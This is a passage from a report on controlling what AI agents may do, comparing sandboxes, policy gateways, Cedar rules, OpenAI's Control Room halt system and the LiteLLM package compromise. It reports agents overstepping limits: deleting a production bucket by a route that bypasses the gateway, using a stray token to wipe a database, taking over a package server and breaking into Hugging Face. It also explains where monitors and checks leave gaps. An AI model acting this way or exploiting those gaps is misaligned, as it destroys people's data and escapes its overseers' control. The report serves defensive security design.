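jcode's *flow* (2026) documents one such runtime, part of a coding agent written in the programming language Go. As in Claude Code, the script has no access to the shell, files or network, and its subagents' tool calls go through jcode's normal permissions and hooks. The default limits on the number of agents are also the same, and a run ends after 30 minutes.

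This design moves the security decision from the script, which a stranger may have written, to code that the script's author doesn't control. The limits on agents and time also apply whatever the script contains. But the design protects data only as well as the subagents' permission checks do. jcode can validate a script before it runs, but this only checks that the script compiles, so a script with a prompt telling a subagent to delete the production bucket would pass.

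jcode's July release carries a warning that the package is not in the latest version of its module, so the design may have changed or moved since then.

### Rules that the employer sets in the runtime

An employer may want to restrict agent software without relying on each user's settings. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for maintaining cloud systems, administrators can forbid a dangerous tool everywhere or require confirmation before each use. They can also allow a tool for one agent, or for a single conversation if an on-call engineer needs a temporary exception.

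A ban on the whole storage tool would be too broad for the release script, because deleting a file from the test bucket and deleting one from production may use the same tool and differ only in an argument. Microsoft recommends hooks for decisions that depend on arguments, but someone has to write them and keep them correct.

A rule in the runtime also applies only to agents that use that runtime. If the developer switched to another coding agent on the same laptop, the old rules would not apply to it, but the storage key would still work.

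### What a sandbox can and cannot stop

A sandbox restricts what programs on a machine can reach, whichever agent started them. Surapani and colleagues rate it complete within its scope because it can control every file, process and network connection. It can stop a command that would erase the laptop's disk, but it can't determine whether an email serves the user's task.

Much of the release script's traffic goes to one storage provider, which hosts both buckets. A filter at the network exit may detect only the provider's address because the rest of the request is encrypted. It would then have to either allow both the clean-up and the harmful deletion or block both. Network checks are more useful when the destination is suspicious, as with the Tor traffic that alerted AISI to its agents' activity.

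### One rule at Amazon's gateway

A gateway can apply more specific rules because it receives the tool's name and arguments. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker acts as a gateway. Amazon sells Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore for the same purpose, and it became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

Suppose the employer removes the storage key from the laptop and makes deletion available only as a tool behind this gateway. A security engineer could then write this rule in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language:

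```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Storage___delete_file",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"release-gateway"
)
when { context.input.bucket == "test" };
```

The "principal" is the caller, the "action" is the tool, and "context.input" holds the arguments. (The gateway's real name would be longer.) If this were the only rule, the gateway would decide as follows:

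| Request | Decision | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delete a file in the test bucket | Allow | The rule permits it |
| Delete a file in the production bucket | Deny | The condition on the bucket is false |
| Delete the whole production bucket | Deny | This needs another tool, and no rule permits that tool |

The gateway denies anything that no rule permits. In Classmethod's test, such a refusal appeared in the log as "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies".

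The model supplies the bucket's name, but a false name wouldn't get around the check, because the tool acts on the same argument that the gateway checked. If the model writes "test", the tool deletes from the test bucket. A rule that relied on a separate "purpose" argument would be much weaker, since the model could write "clean-up" there and still delete anything. Facts about the caller are harder to fake. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that details such as a customer's tier come from the caller's token, which the model can't change.

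Rules can also forbid an action, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. The shortest example in AWS's *Common policy patterns* forbids every call by everyone. Rule changes take effect within a few seconds, so adding this rule would quickly stop all 40 subagents from using the gateway's tools, including any still running after the developer closed the session. It would also block calls from every other agent that uses the gateway.

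When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules always deny, which reduces pointless attempts. Protection still depends on checking each call, because an agent could learn a hidden tool's name elsewhere.

Anderson's third condition also applies to the rules. Cedar has no loops, and Amazon's analysis software can translate rules into mathematical formulas and search them for errors. It can find a rule that permits everything, such as one that applies to orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition that limits the block to orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter.

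This analysis is an advantage over checks written in an ordinary programming language or left to a model. It covers the logic of the rules but not the gateway's own software, and it can't detect that an engineer typed the wrong bucket name.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

An ordinary Cedar rule checks one request at a time, so it can't enforce a limit on the whole run. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension that also uses the session's history. With this extension, a rule can, for example, permit a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. It can also count earlier actions or add up amounts, as the limit of 500 customer records requires.

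However, the caller chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. If the release script's software gave each subagent its own session, 40 subagents could again read 250 records each without reaching the limit. AWS acknowledges that these limits apply within one session, not to everything a caller does. To prevent this, the employer would have to assign the identifiers itself or reject calls whose identifiers don't match the run.

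AWS also advises callers to wait for the response to one action before sending another that depends on it. Parallel subagents don't wait for one another, so a total based on completed reads could leave out those still under way. A rule can cover at most 24 hours. A session's history doesn't extend across Amazon accounts or regions, or to another company's cloud.

If the security team adds or updates a history-based rule during a run, the gateway ends the active sessions, and the agents must start new ones with empty histories. A team that lowers the limit because a run looks suspicious would therefore also reset the count.

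### Google's gateway, and calls that miss it

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway controls traffic for agents on two Google platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. Both route this traffic through the gateway automatically, and administrators can restrict agents to approved gateways. By default, the gateway blocks tools and servers not listed in the company's registry. This setup is close to meeting Anderson's first condition, but only for agents on those platforms.

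The release script runs on a laptop. Google's gateway has a separate mode for programs outside Google Cloud, including Claude Code, that connect to agents and tools inside it. In that mode the gateway can still scan messages for prompt injection, but it does not enforce IAM's rules on who may use which tool. A company that has written IAM rules for its cloud agents could wrongly assume that those rules also cover the developer's laptop.

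Google also offers a check at the service that receives the call. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a rule that blocks every caller from using any tool not marked as read-only. An administrator can apply the rule to a project, a folder or the whole organisation. A call to a tool that deletes files, for example, then fails with an error.

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* specifies that this rule covers only MCP calls to Google's own servers. If the release script's storage were at Google, subagent 17's deletion would still succeed, because it used a command-line tool instead of MCP. To prevent this, the administrator would also need to remove the deletion permission from the developer's key. Callers using MCP need permission to use the tool and permission for the data behind it.

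The rule also relies on the read-only mark being correct. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's description can be wrong from the start or become outdated when someone changes the tool. A tool marked read-only that actually deletes files would pass this check.

### Why a model's refusal is not enough

The model provider could try to prevent the deletion by training the model to refuse such requests or by monitoring for misuse. These measures cover every customer of that model at once, including those who have set no rules. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts even though the companies under attack had no control over the agents.

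Surapani and colleagues argue that training should reduce the number of bad requests but shouldn't be the final check. A trained model obeys its limits most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying until it fails. Its refusal also leaves no record of which rule applied. They add that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and models can learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. This is a reason to put the final check outside the trained model.

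A provider also lacks local knowledge. For example, it may not know that one of two similarly named buckets holds production data unless the name or the conversation makes that clear.

### The same email at five places

Surapani and colleagues show the effect of placement with a worked example, which they did not test on running software. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. In their design, events go as follows:

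1. The assistant receives permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. It reads the invitations, and the software labels their text as untrusted.
3. It tries to fetch the salary. The check refuses because the personnel system is outside the permission and the request derives from untrusted text.
4. It tries to send the email. The check refuses again, because the assistant has no permission to send email and untrusted text may not trigger it.
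5. The software records the decision with the rule that applied. The user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

Neither refusal requires software to recognise the invitation as an attack. The result of the fourth step changes if the check sits elsewhere.

| Where the check sits | What happens to the email |
| :- | :- |
| Next to the model | It can block the call, but doesn't know that the invitation prompted it unless other software reports this. A subagent that calls the email tool another way avoids the check |
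| Around the email tool | It can refuse outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user requested |
| At a gateway to the email service | It finds a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must refuse all such emails or allow this one |
| In the software that runs the agents, with a record of where text came from | It refuses for the right reason |
| At the email service | It can refuse even if the call went round the agent software |

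Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single enforcement point has both the full context and control of every route, so they recommend layering several checks.

Their verdict on the gateway depends on the token being broad. The user in the example never gave permission to send email, so the gateway could also refuse the call if the token only allowed reading the calendar. The gateway does have difficulty if the user has asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, because the permission must then include outside recipients. The gateway can then distinguish the client's email from the attacker's only with information about where the text came from.

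Nobody meant the release script to delete the production bucket, so a narrow rule at a gateway or at the storage service is enough to stop the deletion, without checking what the bug report contained. A public comment that leaks a customer's details is harder to stop, because subagent 17 may have good reason to post comments.

Surapani and colleagues also compare three set-ups. They rate enforcement as substantial in MCP with its authorization rules and in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a check covers each request. However, Bedrock's check uses the permissions of the agent's role and doesn't establish which person's task the call serves. Surapani and colleagues rate enforcement as absent in an illustrative workflow between two organisations, since each organisation applies its own rules and the two make no joint decision. In the release script, the employer's gateway could refuse subagent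 17's request to the database supplier's agent, but it couldn't refuse the queries that agent then makes.

### When the check gives no answer

Each check adds delay. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay at each enforcement point only as "low" or "moderate", without measurements. Muruaga's timings left out network trips. AWS reports how long history-based rules take on each request, so customers can measure the delay in their own systems.

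If the check doesn't respond at all, the tool call may go ahead without it, which is more serious than a delay. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, Copilot Studio waits one second for the outside security service, then allows the call by default. Administrators can choose to block it instead.

The default keeps agents working when the security service has a fault. But the check then fails Anderson's first condition whenever the service is slow, and an attacker who could overload the service might get a harmful call through. Blocking would be safer when a call deletes a bucket, which the company may not be able to restore. For a harmless search, the interruption might do more harm than the risk it prevents. Administrators choose this setting for a whole environment or group of environments, not for each tool. A company that wants to treat deletions more strictly than searches may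 therefore have to run them in separate environments.

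## The argument for centralised enforcement

An employer can let the developer set the limits on the release script, or it can enforce them centrally. Under centralised enforcement, a shared point allows or refuses each call, and the developer who wrote the orchestration code does not control that point. The argument for this approach has four premises.

1. Organisations cannot rely on the authors of orchestration code to limit it.
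2. A company can detect or stop some harms only with a view across subtasks and machines.
3. A central point can sit on the path of every consequential call.
4. Concentrating control costs less than the failures it prevents.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to want a central enforcement point, premise 3 is that one is possible, and premise 4 is that it is worth having. If premise 3 is false for some calls, the argument fails for those calls but may still hold for the rest.

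### Whether authors can limit their own code

The release script's author was honest but wrote a vague prompt and a broad allow rule. A malicious author would write something more dangerous. A model that writes a script may also have read a malicious document first.

One objection is that a script written by a person and reviewed by colleagues deserves more trust than one a model has just produced. Quarry Systems' *The privilege boundary* describes a product built on this view. In agora, its software for running agents, a model may start, check and cancel jobs. Only people, or automated release steps that people have reviewed, may define a new kind of worker or change what a worker can do. The model has nine tools, and an automated test rejects any version of the software that adds another. Without this boundary, a model misled by text in a repository could register a worker that runs an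 attacker's code. Quarry Systems accepts an orchestrator that changes its own workers only if a developer writes it by hand, because a person is then the author.

Human authorship helps most when the program itself makes the dangerous call. Suppose the developer replaced the workflow with an ordinary program that has its own access to the test bucket:

```javascript
const files = await listFiles('test')
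const chosen = await agent(`Which of these files are
  left over from issue ${n}? ${files}`)

for (const name of chosen) {
  if (files.includes(name)) await deleteFile('test', name)
}
```

A reviewer can see from the code that it deletes nothing outside the test bucket, whatever the model answers. This holds only if the subagents can't reach a storage key themselves. The original script is less likely to contain sabotage because a person wrote it carefully, but a reviewer still can't tell from it which commands the model will choose.

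The limits in agora are also set outside the orchestration code, in the worker definitions, which the orchestrating model can't change. But in a small team, the person who writes the script may also define the workers, and then nobody checks that person. So limits that authors set for themselves are worth having, especially in ordinary code, but an employer shouldn't rely on them alone to protect data that the author could destroy.

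### Harms that appear only in the total

The 40 subagents that each read 250 customer records illustrate premise 2, since no single subagent exceeded its limit. Attenuated tokens might prevent this without central enforcement. If the set of actions the developer authorised for the run contains no harmful combination, the subagents can't produce one, however they divide the work, and nobody has to monitor them.

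To protect a deployment password, for example, the company could give any single run tokens for reading secrets or tokens for posting publicly, but never both. To protect the customer list, it could give each of the 40 subagents a token for 12 particular records, for a total of 480 records.

Centralised enforcement also blocks some legitimate work, such as a release that needs both the password and a public announcement, or a task whose subagent turns out to need more than its 12 records.

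Someone also has to issue the first token. A developer who starts three runs could read 1,500 records unless the issuer keeps count across runs, and an issuer that does this is already a shared component outside the developer's control. Tokens can therefore replace the central check on each call more easily than the central decision about what a run may do.

Premise 2 is strongest, then, when a run has a legitimate use for every part of a harmful combination. But seeing every part isn't enough to tell whether the combination is harmful. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper for the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose as an open question how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined information as one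 of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents, alongside enforcement while agents run.

### Calls that never reach the centre

Subagent 17 deleted the bucket with a command-line tool on a laptop, so a gateway would have received nothing to check. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, notes that people often run agents locally under their own accounts because it is convenient, and predicts that local agents will remain in use. Running agents this way makes a central register of them hard to maintain and encourages people to keep permanent keys in local files.

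The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six national cyber agencies, warns that tools may also work outside an agent system's monitoring boundary, and that a compromised agent could use them to send data out unnoticed.

The employer can block commands sent directly from the laptop to the storage service by making the service accept only the gateway's credential and ensuring that no other copy of that credential exists. Keeping the credential free of stray copies takes continual work. PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a forgotten token in an unrelated file, and NIST's specialists warn that even a tightly restricted agent may find such leftover credentials.

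Some consequential calls need no credential from the employer. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents created their own accounts on public sites. The only central place to stop that was the exit from the network. Deleting a file on the laptop doesn't cross the network, so only the laptop's own sandbox can prevent it.

Other organisations' systems are a harder limit, because the employer's gateway receives none of the calls that a supplier's agent makes. Premise 3 is therefore false as stated. A weaker version is true, which is that an organisation can put a central enforcement point in front of its own services and network exit if it removes the other ways in.

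### OpenAI's halt order

Every agent depends on a model for its next step, so whoever runs the model can stop the agent even without control of its tools. OpenAI built a system for this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

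凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's announcement, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
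4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a stored copy of earlier permission decisions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

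This gives close to complete control over what the agents decide next, because a job must ask its model for output whatever tools or stolen credentials it has, but it does not control what the agents have already started. A clean-up program that an agent launched a minute earlier can keep deleting files without the model. Thirty-five seconds is also too long to prevent some accidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

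For slower events, the difficulty is deciding to stop. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI received an alert about agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and found that its agents were using a shared package server to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A faster switch would not have helped that day. It might have helped from 8 July, when agents began the activity that led to the intrusion, but OpenAI did not detect that activity until 19 July.

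### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that uses several providers' models can build a similar control point by sending all its model requests through one gateway. Programmers can run the open-source software LiteLLM as a shared gateway that holds the keys for many providers, or install it as a library inside their own programs. In March 2026, LiteLLM became a test of whether such software is itself too dangerous.

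On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a poisoned version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and soon followed it with 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both versions contained malicious code in the gateway's server program. The code appears to have searched for secrets such as cloud keys, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to a web address resembling the company's own. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but the company still told anyone who had installed LiteLLM before 16:00 without specifying a version to check which one they had received. It also warned that other software, including agent frameworks and orchestration tools, could have installed a poisoned version automatically.

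OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 exposed organizations and 434,000 affected software pipelines, but it is a machine-written summary in an incident database, so both figures should be treated with caution. No other LiteLLM account gives the number of victims.

The attackers probably got in through LiteLLM's automated build system, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. The system ran every step in one shared environment, where each step had access to permanent publishing keys. One step always ran the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner, so when attackers compromised Trivy, it could read the keys.

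This is weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. The malicious code was in the gateway program, which in many companies runs beside a large collection of keys, but it put at risk only people who installed the package directly, whether they wanted a gateway or only a library. Customers who ran the official gateway image were unaffected, because the image specifies the exact version of each component and did not use the poisoned packages. Users of LiteLLM's own cloud service were also unaffected.

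That is weak support for centralisation, because fixing the versions made the difference and a careful developer could have done that on a laptop too. But a central team has to get this right only once, while a company with LiteLLM on 100 laptops depends on 100 people to do it. The case also shows a risk of centralisation, because the build system was itself centralised and one compromised component could read keys meant for another. Dholakia and Jaff's remedies split the system into four isolated environments for tests, scans and publishing, and replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. They also plan to sign releases so that users can check where a package came from.

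### One place for keys, or many

Whether a gateway makes theft worse depends on how the company would otherwise store its keys. Suppose each of 100 laptops has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year. If every laptop has a copy of the same production key, the chance that a thief gets it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 100 laptops hold the same key and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, moving the only copy to a gateway would be safer unless the gateway's own risk were higher than the chance that at least one laptop is compromised. If each laptop instead holds a different, narrow key, an average of one key a year would be stolen. A gateway holding all 100 keys, also with a 1% annual risk, would have the same average loss, but from a 1% chance of losing all 100 keys at once. A company that could survive losing one key but not 100 should prefer to keep separate keys on the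 laptops.

The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, but they may not be. As the LiteLLM case shows, one poisoned package can reach every laptop that installs it on the same morning. Spreading keys across machines therefore gives less protection when all the machines run the same software.

A worse example for premise 4 is the package server at OpenAI. The company set it up so that agents could get software without contacting the internet directly, which made it a shared control point. Because it had to accept requests from so many agents, they could all attack it. In late June, agents took administrator control of the server through a flaw in how it renewed tokens. After it failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flawed functions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and from the next day agents used a different flaw in the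 same kind of server to reach the internet.

Besides checking permissions, this server stored files, renewed tokens and ran add-on programs, so it was far from the small, testable mechanism that Anderson described in 1972. A gateway that only applies rules would give attackers less to exploit, but it would still have flaws. OpenAI concluded that its security controls must be independent of one another, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others.

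The server's failure on 4 July, when sustained traffic from the agents made it unavailable, also shows the bottleneck problem. If a central check refuses calls when it is down, as Control Room does, its failure stops work for everyone. This is a reasonable trade-off for research that a company can pause, but a hospital whose agents handle urgent messages would need a spare gateway and a manual procedure.

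The harm from surveillance is harder to estimate. A gateway that receives every tool call can give an employer a minute-by-minute record of what each employee delegates. The six agencies' guidance recommends monitoring prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as actions. Such records have a legitimate purpose. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to see what an agent did with their authority and contest the result. But checking a storage request requires only the caller, the operation, the bucket and perhaps a running total. An employer that limits the gateway to these gets most of the protection against deletions without collecting everyone's prompts. The employer can keep fuller logs for runs that handle secrets or customer data.

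### The cases compared

The table applies both remedies to the cases. "Central check" means a check at a shared gateway, network exit or model provider. "Narrower credentials" cover fewer operations or less data, or expire sooner. The entries are judgements made with hindsight.

| Case | What a central check would have stopped | What narrower credentials alone would have stopped | What neither would have stopped |
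| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Release script (invented) | The bucket deletion, if only the gateway had a storage key | The bucket deletion | Deletion of the wrong file in the test bucket |
| Forty small reads (invented) | Reads beyond 500 in total | The same, but with some honest work | Inferences from permitted statistics |
| PocketOS | The deletion, if Railway had accepted it only through a gateway | The deletion | The agent's search through unrelated files |
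| UK AI Security Institute test | Traffic to Tor and to sites not on an approved list | Little, because agents made their own accounts | Malicious code sent to a site the agents needed for downloads |
| Salesloft Drift | Little at a customer's gateway; a limit at Salesforce might have cut the exports short | Much of the export | The break-in at Drift |
| Hugging Face intrusion | The route to the internet, if a second, independent check had guarded it | Some uploads to Hugging Face, if the exposed tokens had been read-only | The agents' discovery of unknown flaws |
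| Copilot audit gap | Nothing, because the employee could read the files | Access to files the employee did not need | The missing log entries |
| Espionage campaign | Some of the work, at the model provider | Some movement inside the victims' systems | Similar work on a model that nobody monitors |
| LiteLLM | The transfer of secrets to an unknown address, at a network exit | Probably the publication, if the scanner had been unable to read the publishing keys | Damage by the code on machines that had already installed it |

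Narrower credentials work at least as well as central checks in the plain deletion cases, and they depend on fewer conditions. Central checks add most when the agents need no credential, as in the UK test, or when the harm comes from many actions added together. In the Drift case, the useful place for a central check was the service that held the records, because the thieves had no reason to use the customers' gateways.

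Narrow credentials and central enforcement also support each other. Narrow credentials limit what a call can do if it avoids the gateway, while a central decision about the first grant can help prevent a script's author from getting credentials that are too broad. An employer with time for only one change should usually narrow or remove the keys its agents can reach.

### What official guidance recommends

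The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). They come close to endorsing centralised enforcement, recommending that operators verify each agent's identity and authority while it runs, using "a centralised policy decision point for each request". One of their invented scenarios illustrates the risk of checking only at start-up. A customer-support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a new check.

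The recommendation covers where decisions are made and allows enforcement elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise against relying on any single mechanism. They recommend short-lived credentials, a register of known agents, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and a person should review any request to delete logs. For now, they would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out the release script as written. The guidance cites no experiments comparing central checks with other designs, so it shows what the agencies' experts agree on but not how much a central check would prevent.

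NIST is at an earlier stage. In a paper published in February, Booth and colleagues propose a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in the conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, that listing still described the project as planned. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still invites comments.

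In the meantime, the post by NIST's specialists argues against shared keys, permanent keys and broad access. It also warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who are constantly asked for it start to click "allow" without reading. If an employer required a person to confirm each of the release script's 200 commands, that person would start to approve them unread.

Companies that responded to a separate NIST request for information also favoured a distinct identity for each agent, limited authorisation and fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some of them, such as Okta, sell identity systems and would benefit if regulators required these measures.

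### Central policy, local enforcement

An employer can set rules centrally and enforce them near each service. NIST's specialists point to AuthZEN, a standard format for an enforcement point to request a decision from a separate service. They also mention transaction tokens, a proposed way to carry the limits of a request along a chain of agents.

For the release script, a mixed design might work like this:

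1. The security team writes the rules in one place. Runs may delete test files and read up to 500 customer records, and deleting production data needs a person's approval.
2. When a run starts, a central service issues each subagent a signed grant that lasts five minutes, and gives each cloud a share of the 500 records.
3. The laptop's sandbox, the storage service and each cloud's gateway check ordinary calls against these grants without contacting the centre.
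4. For a production deletion, or a public post after someone has read a secret, the local check asks the centre and refuses if it gets no answer.
5. All the local checks send their decisions to a log that the subagents can't change.

The central service needs a key to sign grants but no storage key, so a thief who only copied its files could not read the buckets directly. A thief who took the signing key could still forge grants. The company would have to guard that key closely and make the storage service require separate proof of approval before deleting production data.

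Local checks are faster and keep working through a short outage, but their information may be out of date. If a subagent makes a call every three seconds, it can make 100 calls before a five-minute grant expires, and 40 subagents can make 4,000. With a delay of 35 seconds, like Control Room's, the total would be about 470. Checking each call, as the six agencies request, would reduce this almost to nothing, but every call would then depend on the centre. It makes sense to accept the delay for deleting test files, which the company can restore, but not for deleting production data.

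### Who should run the centre

Within one company, the security team can run the central service, and the developers whose scripts it limits should not be able to change it. The employer and its database supplier have no such arrangement by default. Reid and colleagues describe how the available controls depend more on shared frameworks and collective action as agents cross more organisational boundaries. The organisations' interests may also conflict.

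For individual calls, the two companies don't need a common centre. Let E be the set of actions the employer has delegated for the task and S the set the supplier permits. The supplier should allow only

E ∩ S

If the employer's grant covers three customer records and the supplier's rules permit 100, the supplier's agent may read only those three. Either company can refuse an action, but neither can extend what the other allows. The supplier must enforce both limits because only its systems receive the final database request. The employer therefore has to trust the supplier, or require signed receipts and the right to inspect its logs.

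The contract also has to cover stopping a run. If the employer halts its own agents, the supplier's agent may keep working on the last request it received. The companies could agree on a shared identifier for each run and a deadline for the supplier to stop work after a halt order.

A total that spans both companies needs a shared counter. Either company could run it, but the other would have to disclose how much work its agents do. A marketplace where many companies' agents trade could run the counter itself and require its members to report to it. This would give the marketplace operator a detailed view of its members' business, which is a serious problem if the operator also competes with them. The counter needs only a run identifier, the type of action and a quantity, so members could refuse to send anything more. They could also choose an independent body to run it, though that body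 would have to be as secure as any of their own gateways.

On the open internet, agents may deal with strangers who have signed no contract, and no central authority can set a limit for both sides. Reid and colleagues find some risks there that no existing organisation can address. NIST's planned project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially. For now, a service that deals with unknown agents must rely on its own checks, and an employer can control only which outside services its agents contact and what they take with them.
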